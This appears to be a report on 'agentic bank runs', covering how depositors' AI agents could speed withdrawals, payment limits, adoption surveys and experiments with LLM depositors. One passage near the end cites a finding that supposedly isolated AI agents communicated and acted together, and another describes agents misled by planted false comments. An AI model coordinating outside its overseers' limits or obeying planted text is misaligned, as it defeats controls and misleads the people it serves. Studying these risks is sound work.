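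| Having an account there | No time if it exists; minutes to days for a household, often weeks for a company | Fills in the forms at once | The new bank's identity checks |
| Passing security checks | Seconds to minutes; hours if a second signatory is away | No time if the owner has approved the transfer in advance | The old bank's fraud controls |
| Sending the payment | Minutes | Seconds | Opening hours, limits and the bank's own capacity |
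| Settlement | Seconds to days, depending on the system | The same | All of it |

### Noticing and deciding

Phillips, an assistant professor at Georgia State University's business school, describes how such an agent could work. Companies such as Plaid already run connections that let outside apps read a customer's bank account and send orders to it. A language model can turn a plain-English instruction into the code those connections need. If the agent also receives live news and market data, it can act on an instruction long after its owner gave it.

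An older app called Digit studied its users' spending and automatically moved spare cash into savings, but its developers had to write the rules. An AI agent can work from an instruction as vague as "minimise my risk of loss". Phillips imagines many of Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors giving agents instructions like that in March 2023. The agents read the press release about the bond sale, conclude that the bank has become riskier and move the money, each acting only for its own owner.

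Suppose a company already has an account at another bank. Its treasurer notices the news after 30 minutes, spends two hours reading and telephoning, waits 30 minutes for a colleague's approval and sends a wire that takes ten minutes. The whole withdrawal takes three hours and ten minutes. If an agent takes one minute to notice the news and another to judge it, but the colleague still has to approve, the total drops to 42 minutes. Removing the approval as well reduces it to 12 minutes.

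The time saved at one company understates the effect on the bank, because treasurers also notice news at different times. If 100 such companies hold $10 million each and their treasurers come across the news at random over eight hours, the bank loses about $2 million a minute. If all of them use agents that read it in the same minute, the bank loses nothing for 42 minutes and then $1 billion almost at once. The approvals would not all take exactly 30 minutes, so the real outflow would be less abrupt, but most of it would still fall within an hour or so.

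Judging the news is the step where agents could also slow a run down. Silicon Valley Bank's losses were visible in its accounts long before the press release, and an agent that read those accounts might have moved its owner's money months earlier, when the bank had time to replace it. An agent might also decide that the news did not matter. Phillips expects only three or four language models to be on the market, which would mean that at least a quarter of agents respond identically. That claim is too strong, because there are already more than four models and owners will give their agents different instructions. Experiments can measure how similarly agents judge the same bank, and the next section covers them.

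### Getting the money out

An agent can pick the safest or best-paying bank in seconds, but this helps little if its owner has no account there. The agent can fill in an application, but the new bank still has to check who the customer is. Software often does this in minutes for a household, but for a company the bank may want to know who owns it and who may sign for it, and staff usually have to read the documents. A cautious owner can avoid the delay by opening a second account in advance. Agents would make spare accounts easier to keep, so more owners may already have one when a run begins.

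Security checks may still delay an agent. If a bank asks the owner to approve a transfer on their phone, the agent cannot do it unless the owner has given it control of the phone. But the owner can approve a type of transfer beforehand, and the bank may then ask for nothing more. Banks also stop payments that look like fraud, such as a sudden transfer of a customer's entire balance ordered by software at 3 a.m.

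The old bank also has to process the order, and *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* limits how fast its simulated banks can do so. Signature Bank sent only about 2.6 payments a minute while the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open late for it. A shortage of cash may have held it back as much as its systems did. In either case, agents could have placed every order in the first minute without getting the money any sooner, though the bank and its supervisors would have seen the whole queue at once.

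### What the payment systems allow

Payment systems set limits of their own. The table gives the hours and limits in force at the end of 2025.

| System | Hours | Limit per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fedwire (US, large payments) | 9 p.m. to 7 p.m. Eastern for each business day, starting the evening before | Just under $10 billion |
| FedNow (US, instant, run by the Federal Reserve) | Always open | $10 million |
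| RTP (US, instant, run by a company that large banks own) | Always open | $10 million |
| SEPA Instant (euro payments) | Always open; payments arrive within 10 seconds | None across the system, though customers can set their own |
| Faster Payments (UK) | Always open | £1 million |
| CHAPS (UK, large payments) | 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. on working days | None |

Fedwire is closed for 50 hours over an ordinary weekend, from 7 p.m. on Friday until 9 p.m. on Sunday. That closure gave officials much of the time they used in March 2023. Of today's two instant payment systems, RTP had a limit of $1 million per payment that month, and FedNow did not yet exist. Both now carry payments of up to $10 million while Fedwire is closed.

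By the Sunday evening, Signature's customers were waiting for nearly $8 billion, which 800 instant payments of $10 million each could have delivered. Payments on that scale would have used up the bank's cash before regulators finished arguing about its figures.

The limits apply to each payment, not to each customer's total. A British company with £50 million can move it in one CHAPS payment during the working day or in 50 Faster Payments of £1 million each at midnight. An agent can easily make 50 payments, which would be tedious for a person, so a cap on payment size restrains agents less than people. Individual banks can set stricter limits, including daily ones, and many do for ordinary customers. In the United States, a bank can also choose to receive instant payments without letting its customers send them.

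The firmest limit on a run through RTP or FedNow is the money available for payments. RTP payments come out of funds that banks have set aside for the purpose, and RTP rejects a payment once the sending bank's share has run out. FedNow payments come out of the bank's account at the Federal Reserve. A run through these systems can therefore drain a bank's ready cash within minutes, at any hour, but it can go no further until the bank finds more. On a weekend, a bank that would otherwise have reached Monday with its cash intact could have to stop paying on Saturday.

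### Who had agents by late 2026

The best figures on adoption come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey of British financial firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates their conduct. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 answered the full set of questions, including those on agents. The percentages below refer to those 105 firms, and one firm can appear in several rows.

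| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Roughly how many |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing a person's approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The most common agents write code or help with office work. No more than 9% of firms used agents for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or executing trades, or expected to within the next year. The survey results may not represent the whole industry, because firms willing to answer long questions about agents may well be keener users of them.

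These figures count agents that work for banks, insurers and investment firms. The agents that matter for a run belong to depositors, so the figures do not measure the risk of a run. A bank's coding assistant, for example, cannot withdraw a customer's savings. Some financial firms are also large depositors, such as an insurer with cash at several banks, and in their case the low figure for payments is mildly reassuring.

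Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on the November 2026 assessment by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system. The committee thinks the use of agents in systemically important functions is still limited, but warns that widespread use could speed up movements of deposits and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every agent works as intended. The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that agents have become more sophisticated since July and that recent incidents have shown how hard they are to control.

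Evidence on depositors' own agents is thinner. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for consumers, on 8 September 2026, and it topped the App Store rankings within 10 days, according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026). Many people have evidently tried it, but they may not have trusted it with their savings. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) found that only 35% of consumers would let an agent access their saved payment details.

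PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that the brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week in October. That is very few for a firm with tens of millions of accounts, although the count excludes any attempts Schwab failed to detect.

Small businesses may matter more than households in a run involving AI agents, because a company that keeps its payroll in one account can easily exceed the deposit insurance limit and already opens its accounting software every day. In October 2026, Intuit added Meta's Muse to its accounting software, QuickBooks, to give entrepreneurs faster access to payments and other financial services (Adams, 2026, *How Meta's Muse aids Intuit's push into small business banking*).

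### Slok's agentic bank run

The phrase "agentic bank run" spread after Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, used it as the title of a note on 27 September 2026. Slok argues that if agents such as Muse moved every household's cash from checking accounts paying 0.1% to accounts paying 3.3% to 5.0%, banks would be short of the cheap money that funds much of their lending. Beliūnas (2026), in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money*, quotes the note and replies that most of the cash would never leave the banking system. Agents would change who gets paid for holding it, so bank profits would fall long before total deposits did.

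JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Bank of America alone pay no interest on about $1.6 trillion of their customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). Paying 4% on all of it would cost them $64 billion a year, but they would not have to pay that much because customers keep some of this money on hand for bills. Investors still took the idea seriously. Shares in JPMorgan and Wells Fargo had each dropped about 3% in one day the week before Slok's note, as Muse climbed the rankings.

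The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了？* (2026) reports that Ebrahim Poonawala, an analyst at Bank of America, thinks agents might succeed where price-comparison websites had not. A chatbot can only tell customers they earn too little interest, he says, whereas an agent can find the idle cash, compare rates and make the transfer.

When savers move money to earn more interest, their withdrawals don't give other customers a reason to hurry, as withdrawals do in a panic. Moving $10,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 4% earns an extra $390 a year, so waiting a day costs about $1.07, whether or not other customers leave. In a panic, an uninsured depositor can lose thousands of dollars by waiting an hour, and every withdrawal by someone else increases the danger. Agents looking for yield might still move quickly, since doing so takes them no extra effort, but a bank or regulator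 could slow them down without doing savers much harm.

A slow drain can still make a later panic more likely. Suppose the invented bank, which has $10 million in cash, $90 million in good loans, $92 million in deposits and $8 million of equity, earns $5 million a year on its loans and spends $2.5 million on staff and branches. It pays 0.1% interest on half of its deposits and 3% on the other half, which leaves a profit of about $1.1 million.

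Agents now move the cheap half of the deposits elsewhere, and the bank replaces it with money that costs 4%. Its interest bill rises by about $1.8 million and it starts losing $720,000 a year, even though its assets are as good as before and nobody has panicked.

But each year's loss lowers the run threshold. If hurried buyers pay 80 cents on the dollar, each dollar of equity covers the loss from selling $5 of loans for $4. The bank can therefore withstand withdrawals of $10 million plus four times its equity, or $42 million at the start. Suppose uninsured depositors hold $35 million. In the first year, the bank would survive even if they all withdrew their money. After three years of losses, its equity is down to $5.84 million and its threshold to about $33.4 million, so the same withdrawals would make it fail.

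This assumes that managers do nothing for three years. But they could cut costs, raise capital or charge borrowers more, and supervisors would see the losses in the accounts. The drain could also harm the bank much sooner. A bank that cannot replace the deposits has to sell assets, which turns a paper loss into a public one. Silicon Valley Bank's run began after it announced such a sale. Falling share prices could also turn a drain into a run, because an agent instructed to leave any bank whose shares drop sharply would leave whether investors feared insolvency or only lower profits.

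### Which obstacles will last

Within days of Slok's note, Crosman reported experts' reply that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made such runs unlikely for now. Those obstacles surely do make it unlikely that an agent will soon empty all consumers' accounts, but a run requires far less than that. Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits on its worst day. Nearly all of them were uninsured, and few of those belonged to ordinary consumers. The day after Crosman's article, Vigna (2026) wrote in the same newspaper, in the column *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, that Slok might be premature, but "not that premature".

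In one week in October 2026, JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Schwab all said that outside agents could not move customers' money. This was the most visible obstacle to agents in late 2026. Phillips had expected banks to allow agents because customers would want them, but the biggest firms' first response was to refuse.

This barrier may not last, because part of it is contractual and banks can change their terms. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) reported that banks were rewriting their terms of service to ban agents. Bank of America was already working out liability rules with agent developers. JPMorgan was building Smart Cash, a tool to move clients' money automatically between checking accounts and better-paying brokerage products. A bank is unlikely to design its own agent to move deposits out of the bank, but customers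 who get used to automatic transfers may want them from rivals too.

The bans also don't prevent the biggest time savings. PYMNTS notes that the four firms still let authorised services read balances. An agent with that access can watch the news, judge it, choose another bank and prepare the transfer, then alert its owner. The owner still has to log in and send the money, but that takes only a few minutes. This removes most of the hours that people used to spend noticing and deciding, and it could prompt thousands of owners to move their money at the same moment. Some of them would be asleep, though, and some would wait to see what happened.

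Inertia is harder to assess. Agents remove the effort of making each transfer, but people must first set up an agent and trust it with their money. Someone who has ignored a better savings rate for ten years may ignore Muse as well. Phillips suggests this could change if Apple offered iPhone owners a version of Siri that maximised their interest for a small fee. If they could accept with one tap, inertia would favour keeping the agent, because people rarely switch off a service they have accepted. That makes Slok's migration plausible within a few years for insured households, but it gives them no new reason to panic.

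Other obstacles look more likely to remain. Banks must identify their customers, and fraud gives them a strong reason to keep checking unusual payments. Agents cannot make a payment system settle faster or withdraw cash that a bank does not have. The limits on instant payments look less permanent. The RTP network's limit has risen from $25,000 to $10 million since 2017, mainly because businesses wanted to send larger sums.

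Large companies face few of the obstacles that slow households. A corporate treasurer watches the company's cash every day and usually has accounts at several banks. The company's software already sends payment orders to those banks under contracts with them, so a ban on consumer agents that use borrowed passwords would not affect it. A single Fedwire payment can move billions of dollars. Most of the company's balance is uninsured, which gives it a reason to withdraw the money quickly.

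A treasury's delays come mostly from the company's own rules. Many companies require two people to approve a large payment, limit how much they may keep at any one bank, or have loans that oblige them to bank with the lender. An agent cannot cancel a loan agreement, but the company can change its approval rules whenever it likes. Companies require two signatures mainly to prevent theft and mistakes. A transfer between a company's own accounts at two banks carries little risk of theft, so the company could reasonably approve it in advance. In the earlier example, advance approval cut the withdrawal time from 42 minutes to 12.

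The British survey covers only financial firms, so it cannot show how many other companies have made this change. Supervisors could find out by asking each bank's largest depositors how they approve transfers.

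## Experiments on whether AI depositors run together

An AI agent that withdraws quickly endangers a bank only if many other depositors withdraw at about the same time. To test whether AI depositors would do so, researchers have given AI models a stake in a simulated bank or fund and let them choose whether to withdraw. The results look contradictory. In one experiment, language models never withdrew from a strong fund, while in another they caused 77% of the banks to fail, although all of those banks would have survived if their depositors had stayed.

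### How a program learns to run

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, put two kinds of AI into the same game. Fifty investors each hold one share in a fund, and 30 of them must decide, all at once, whether to redeem it for 1 or stay. The fund's investments pay $2\theta$ per share, where $\theta$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how good they are. To raise 1 of cash, the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If $W$ others redeem, staying pays

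$$2\theta\cdot\frac{50-1.25W}{50-W}.$$

At a $\theta$ of 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 do. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are then both equilibria, as at a fragile bank, and the same is true for any $\theta$ between 0.5 and about 0.77. Redeeming is always better below that range, and staying is always better above it. Unlike a bank in a run, the fund can always pay everyone who redeems, so nobody has to rush to redeem before the others.

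One kind of AI was Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. The program starts out knowing nothing about the fund. For each level of $\theta$ it keeps one score for redeeming and one for staying, and after every attempt it updates the score of the action it took:

$$\text{new score}=0.9\times\text{old score}+0.1\times\text{payoff}.$$

Each program normally takes the action with the higher score but sometimes picks at random to learn what the other one pays. In the experiment, each program practised 500,000 times. It chose at random almost every time at the start and less than 1% of the time by the end.

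Thirty of these programs, with no way to communicate, all redeemed when $\theta$ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. That is the best rule for an investor who expects each of the others to redeem with a 50% chance, which is roughly how the programs behave early in training.

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default by making the investments pay 2 with probability $\theta$ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff from staying was unchanged, so an investor who cares only about averages would behave as before. But the programs now redeemed at values of $\theta$ up to about 0.85, well into the range where staying is better even if everyone else leaves.

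Suppose $\theta$ is 0.8, nobody else redeems and a program has correctly scored staying at 1.6. Each default takes a tenth off that score, so five in a row cut it to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance that any given five attempts all default is only 0.03%, but such streaks do occur over a long training. The program then switches to redeeming and stays only when it picks at random, which happens less and less often, so it gets little evidence to correct its mistake. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. The program's redeeming also lowers what the other programs earn by staying.

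The effect may be weaker with bank deposits, because uninsured depositors usually get part of their money back when a bank fails, and smaller losses weaken the effect. When a default returned 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average payoff unchanged, the programs stopped redeeming in cases where staying was always better. But Anand and colleagues also tested a version closer to a bank, in which every investor could leave and the fund paid them in order until it ran out of money. In that version, the programs redeemed at values of $\theta$ up to about 0.95.

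These results apply more directly to trading software than to personal agents such as Meta's Muse, which run on language models. They would matter for deposits if a company trained its cash-management software this way.

### The same model with different expectations

The other 30 investors were copies of DeepSeek R1, a language model from 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anand and colleagues gave each copy the same description of the game and set the model's randomness to zero. All the copies redeemed from weak funds and stayed in strong ones, but when $\theta$ was in the middle range, some redeemed and others stayed. Default risk made almost no difference because the copies compared average payoffs.

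Anand and colleagues used a second language model to sort the written reasoning. The investors rarely got the arithmetic wrong. In the version with default risk and a $\theta$ of 0.55, for instance, they estimated on average that leaving became the better choice at 13.6 redemptions, and the correct number is 13.3. They differed over what the other investors would do. Investors stayed if they expected everyone to settle on the best common outcome, and redeemed if they expected the others to play safe, gave both choices equal odds or prepared for the worst. Tiny numerical differences between runs of the model were enough to change which line of reasoning it followed. Economic theory does not settle which outcome to expect either, because it allows both, as Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) note in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*.

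Customers who all use the same model may therefore not all act the same way, which weakens the simplest version of the correlated-action argument. But this gives a bank little protection. A bank that can survive losing 40% of its deposits needs to know whether 30% or 50% will leave, and in this range nobody could predict which.

The language models became more predictable when each investor got a slightly different private estimate of $\theta$. They all reasoned like the depositors in Goldstein and Pauzner's model, redeeming if their estimate was below a cutoff, which is about 0.57 by the paper's formula. With a true $\theta$ of 0.55 and errors of up to 0.05, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, in line with their estimates. Q-learning programs, by contrast, redeemed more when the estimates were noisy.

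This second result may not carry over to real deposits. The prompt supplied the payoff formula and the exact size of the errors, and the agents named the textbook game in some of their written reasoning. An agent reading a press release would not have that formula. Anand and colleagues tested a plain-language description without equations and got similar behaviour, but only in the version without private estimates.

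The prompt's wording also had some effect. Fewer investors redeemed when it mentioned only "Action A" and "Action B" instead of funds and money. Anand and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback has made language models cautious about anything that sounds financial. If so, an agent told to "protect my savings" may withdraw more readily than it would on the numbers alone. All of these results, however, come from one model and three repetitions.

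### Twelve chances to leave

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) let depositors choose over 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money. The bank has 15 depositors with 15 units of money in total. It holds 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit if the bank keeps them and 0.85 if it sells early. A depositor who withdraws gets 1 per unit, and one who stays for all 12 rounds gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank becomes insolvent once it has paid out about 8.5, or 57% of its deposits. It can pay out at most 3.75 per round, so a run takes at least three rounds to make it insolvent.

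In the basic version, depositors cannot communicate. They see the bank's cash, its assets and the share of deposits withdrawn in the previous round. Fu and colleagues tested seven language models and ran five episodes with each. In each episode, the same model played every depositor. The bank failed in 27 of the 35 episodes (77%).

Part of this comes from the way the depositors answer. Each reports a probability of leaving rather than a decision to leave or stay, and the simulator then uses that probability to decide at random whether the depositor leaves. A depositor who reports only 7% every round has a 58% chance of having left by the end of round 12. If all 15 did the same, the bank would on average lose slightly more than it can bear. The depositors could not allow for this, because the prompt did not tell them how many rounds there were. They also became alarmed, as the average reported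 probability rose towards 53%. But a run could start while depositors were so mildly cautious that they would have stayed if asked for a yes-or-no decision.

The prompt may have pushed the models further towards withdrawing. It instructs the model to simulate "the behavior of a single depositor" and includes a reminder that heavy withdrawals may indicate higher risk. A model simulating a depositor predicts how a person would behave, which may differ from what it would do with its user's money.

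Fu and colleagues also chose the bank's finances so that its survival would depend on its depositors. A depositor who stays gains 0.114 if the bank survives and loses about 0.16 if it fails at the point of insolvency. With those stakes, the cutoff formula from the theory of global games implies that depositors should run on any bank that can pay out less than about 59% of its deposits. This bank can pay out 57%, just below that cutoff. The formula assumes a single decision, so it is only a rough guide here, but it shows why the 77% figure should not be read as a forecast for ordinary banks.

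Calibration cannot be the whole explanation, though. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with four of the models and a healthier bank, which had more cash and better-paying assets. By the same solvency rule, it could pay out about 77% of its deposits, well above a cutoff of about 63%, but it still failed in 17 of 20 episodes. Either the models withdraw more readily than they should under the theory, or the repeated lottery and the wording of the prompt matter more than the bank's finances.

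### Promises to stay

Fu and colleagues then gave depositors three ways to commit themselves:

- **Paid promises.** The bank offers a bonus to depositors who agree not to withdraw for a set time. They cannot back out, and they get the bonus only if the bank survives.
- **Unpaid agreements.** The bank asks depositors to promise to stay but offers nothing in return. A depositor who signs can leave after one round's notice.
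- **Depositor coalitions.** Depositors form a group by themselves, and joining it blocks their withdrawals. Members can see each other's balances and may vote to publish the group's total. Leaving takes three rounds' notice, and nobody who leaves can rejoin.

The table shows how many of five banks survived with each model.

| Model | No promises | Paid promises | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
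| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Share of banks that failed** | **77%** | **46%** | **29%** | **26%** |

Coalitions did best on average, but by only one episode over unpaid agreements. All nine bank failures under coalitions occurred with the two GPT models, where coalitions barely helped. With five episodes in each cell, the individual results are rough. The true survival rate could be as low as 57% where the bank survived all five episodes, and as high as 43% where it survived none.

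The promises work partly because the simulator enforces them, so committed money cannot leave. The bank fails only after losing about 8.5 of its 15 units, so withdrawals cannot make it fail once depositors have committed the other 6.5, provided that it owes no bonuses and nobody gives notice. Coalitions reached an average of 6.35 units in the first round, and a run needs at least three rounds, so these early commitments can make the bank almost safe before a run can build.

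Commitments also seem to make uncommitted depositors less likely to withdraw. When coalitions were possible, uncommitted depositors reported about a 20% chance of withdrawing, while the chance approached 53% when there were no promises. One depositor played by Claude Sonnet 5 put its chance at 5%, citing the total that others had promised to leave in the bank and the absence of withdrawals.

Fu and colleagues conclude that promises have to spread before defensive withdrawals start triggering more withdrawals. In the episodes where depositors could make promises, 58% of banks survived if no more than a fifth of the money was committed within three rounds, compared with 91% if more than four-fifths was. These figures somewhat overstate the value of early promises, because models less prone to withdraw are probably also more likely to commit early.

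Paying for promises was the least effective method. The bonuses add to the bank's debts and bring it closer to insolvency, so the banks offered them sparingly. Depositors committed 8.9 units on average when the bank paid, 10.2 when it asked without paying and 11.9 in coalitions.

Actual depositors would have a harder choice than those in the experiment, where every bank could repay everyone if they all stayed. Joining a coalition would make sense at the invented bank with $90 million of good loans. At the version whose borrowers will repay only $80 million, members' money would be stuck in the bank while other depositors withdrew theirs. A coalition would also need an enforceable contract. If a run might last only minutes, depositors would have to sign the contract before any trouble appeared, when few of them would see a reason to.

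A model that avoids runs in one game may not avoid them in another. Fu and colleagues also tested a game in which eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans as they fall due. With DeepSeek's model, no bank had ever failed in the earlier game, but the borrower failed in all five episodes without promises. With Claude Sonnet 5, every bank had failed without promises, but the borrower survived in three of the five episodes. Unpaid agreements, rather than coalitions, worked best in this game.

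### How alarm spreads from bank to bank

Depositors at a real bank can also talk to each other and to customers of other banks. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* simulates this for March 2023 with three banks, modelled on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), First Republic and a sound regional bank. Each bank has 50 depositors, all played by GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model.

In every round, depositors see the bank's accounts, an index of its default risk, the last round's withdrawals and their contacts' posts. They then decide whether to withdraw and may write a post, which their contacts see in the next round. A few depositors have very many contacts, as on Twitter in 2023. Withdrawals raise the risk index, which gives depositors another reason to withdraw in the next round. If 40% of SVB's depositors withdraw in the first round, the index rises from 5% to 10.4%.

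Alarm about SVB can reach First Republic's customers in three ways. Some depositors have ties to both banks, posts spread through the network of contacts, and general bad news about SVB raises First Republic's risk index. Switching these channels on and off shows how much each one matters.

| Channels switched on | First Republic failures in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| General news only | 1 |
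| Network of contacts only | 1 |
| Shared depositors only | 4 |
| Shared depositors and network | 13 |
| All three | 17 |

Shared depositors spread alarm from SVB to First Republic, and well-connected customers there spread it further. Neither channel is very dangerous on its own. The regional bank survived every simulation with all three channels on, but it was set up with few ties to SVB and with customers who were less sensitive to SVB's troubles.

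The same pattern appeared when a simple formula for fear replaced the language model, so the study's results are better evidence about networks than about how AI depositors would differ from people.

The study also reports one full run of the March 2023 scenario with the language model. The withdrawal rate was 81.3% among uninsured depositors and 34.5% among insured ones. SVB lost 30% of its deposits and First Republic lost 40%, and both failed. The regional bank lost 6% and survived.

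The bank totals look realistic mainly because of the simulator's rules. Banks could pay out no more than 10% of their original deposits per round, and the simulated authorities closed SVB once it had lost 25% and First Republic once it had lost 35%. If withdrawals reached the cap in each round, SVB would close at 30% and First Republic at 40%, no matter how many more depositors tried to withdraw. The cap probably also explains how SVB could lose only 30% of its deposits, almost all of them uninsured, when 81.3% of uninsured depositors withdrew. That figure must be based on decisions to withdraw, many of which the cap blocked.

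The gap between insured and uninsured depositors is more informative, since it goes in the direction that theory predicts. But 34.5% is a high withdrawal rate for insured depositors, who had nothing to lose, and payment records from March 2023 show hardly any sign of a run by households. The prompt may be partly responsible for this result too. The published template for a single bank includes the rule that a depositor is more likely to withdraw if neighbours are worried or if many people withdrew in the last round, so a model that follows the crowd is following its instructions.

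### Following others and thinking alike

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested whether language models follow a crowd by having them repeat classic studies in which investors get a private clue about an asset and can also see what others have done. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their own clue 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. It also reports that chains of investors ignoring their own clues and copying each other made up 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of people's. However, Hansen and Lee could induce the models to herd by changing the set-up.

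These results are reassuring about speculative bubbles but only partly reassuring about runs. In these studies, another investor's choice is only a hint about what the asset is worth, whereas a withdrawal from a bank also changes what the remaining depositors will get. An agent with no tendency to copy others could therefore still conclude that it should withdraw.

Agents can also act alike without watching each other. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 market situations. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how similar the rest was. More capable models behaved more alike, while models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different ones. Averaging across a large group of models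 would remove only about half of the variation in a single model's trades. If deposits work the same way, customers who use agents from several AI companies will behave more alike than the number of companies suggests.

Whether that similarity does harm depends on the information the AIs receive. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that AI traders kept prices closer to true value than traders who bought and sold at random. They then showed every AI trader the same eight comments, all wrongly claiming that the published estimate of value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the traders to act on the lower figure, so the test partly measured whether they follow instructions. Still, the result suggests that one false report about a bank could cause the kind of shared error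 that starts a run.

All these experiments control which agents can communicate, but agents in real systems may communicate despite such limits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated and acted together in an incident in July 2026.

### One decision or many

The calm investors in Anand and colleagues' experiment and the nervous depositors in Fu and colleagues' have more in common than the results suggest. Anand and colleagues' language models made only one decision, and at a middling fund some redeemed while others stayed. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.55 and 14 of the 30 redeem. If the other 16 could see this and choose again, leaving would now pay them slightly more than staying. The split looks like disagreement because the game ends there, but in a game with twelve decisions it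 could be the first round of a run.

The comparison also depends on which funds and banks the researchers chose. Anand and colleagues tested funds ranging from hopeless to excellent, so their result includes the calm behaviour at the strong ones. Fu and colleagues used only one bank in their main experiment, and it was near its tipping point. Their test of a healthier bank is the best evidence that language models can also run when, in theory, they should stay, but it covered only 20 episodes.

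In each episode, one model played all the depositors, so averaging the seven models' results does not give a forecast for a bank whose customers use different models. If each depositor holds one unit, the bank with 15 depositors fails after nine withdrawals. If nine customers used a model that was quick to withdraw, the bank could fail even if the other six left their money in. If only four did, the others might ignore them, or might see about a quarter of the deposits withdrawn and withdraw too. Nobody has yet run the experiment with several models at one bank.

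The models may also behave differently in a crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* points out that no experiment has tested whether agents act more alike when markets are under stress, when it would matter most. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, finds mixed evidence on herding and notes that nobody has tested whether herding would dominate in live markets.

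None of the experiments measures how long a run would take in real time. In Anand and colleagues' experiment, investors act only once, and in Fu and colleagues' experiment, a round has no set length. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* counts a round as about four hours. With the 10% cap, the simulated SVB needs three rounds, or about 12 hours, to reach its closing point. Halving the length of a round would halve that time even if the depositors made the same decisions.

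A test of speed would have to give agents news as it appears, let them act whenever they choose and send their orders through a payment system with realistic limits. It could then measure how long after the first warning half of the withdrawals arrive, and whether using several models instead of one spreads them out. Existing experiments don't provide either result, and supervisors need both to estimate how much time they would have to intervene.

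## Guarantees and liquidity arranged before a run

Nobody has yet measured how long a run by AI agents would last, but deposit insurance should work about as well in a three-minute run as in a three-week one. So should a central bank loan arranged before anyone withdraws, against assets the central bank has already valued. Officials make the hard decisions about both in calm times, when they can spend months on them.

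In the theory of global games, depositors run if the share of deposits the bank can pay out, $k$, is below $l/(g+l)$, where $g$ is the gain from staying if the bank survives and $l$ is the loss from staying if it fails. Insurance lowers this cutoff by reducing $l$, and a loan arranged in advance raises $k$. Both effects hold however fast the withdrawals would be.

### How much insurance a bank needs

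The invented bank, with $10 million in cash, $90 million in good loans and $92 million in deposits, can pay out $42 million before hurried sales make it insolvent. Suppose insured customers stay, and the others run if the bank can pay out less than 80% of their money. If uninsured deposits come to $U$ million, they run when

$$\frac{42}{U}<0.8,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad U>52.5.$$

Insuring about $40 million of the deposits is therefore enough to prevent a run. Insuring $50 million makes the bank safe even if every uninsured depositor leaves.

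US deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank, for each ownership category, such as single or joint accounts. The European Union's limit is €100,000, and Britain raised its limit from £85,000 to £120,000 in December 2025. The FDIC's *Options for Deposit Insurance Reform*, written after the March 2023 runs, reports that more than 99% of American accounts were under the limit. But the few accounts above it were so large that uninsured deposits reached 46.6% of the total in 2021, the highest share since 1949.

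The FDIC compared three deposit insurance reforms. A single limit for all accounts, even one in the millions, would leave many of the largest balances uninsured. Insuring all deposits would largely end runs, but the insurance fund would have to be 70–80% larger, and deposits might draw money out of other markets. The FDIC thought much higher cover for business payment accounts, the third option, offered the most stability for its cost. Companies find it hard to split their payroll among several banks, and they rarely choose a payment account as an investment. If they lose the money, their workers and suppliers suffer too.

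The main difficulty is deciding which accounts qualify, since banks and customers would have a reason to relabel other accounts so that they qualify too. AI agents also weaken one argument for this option, because an agent could manage payroll across ten banks much more easily than a bookkeeper can.

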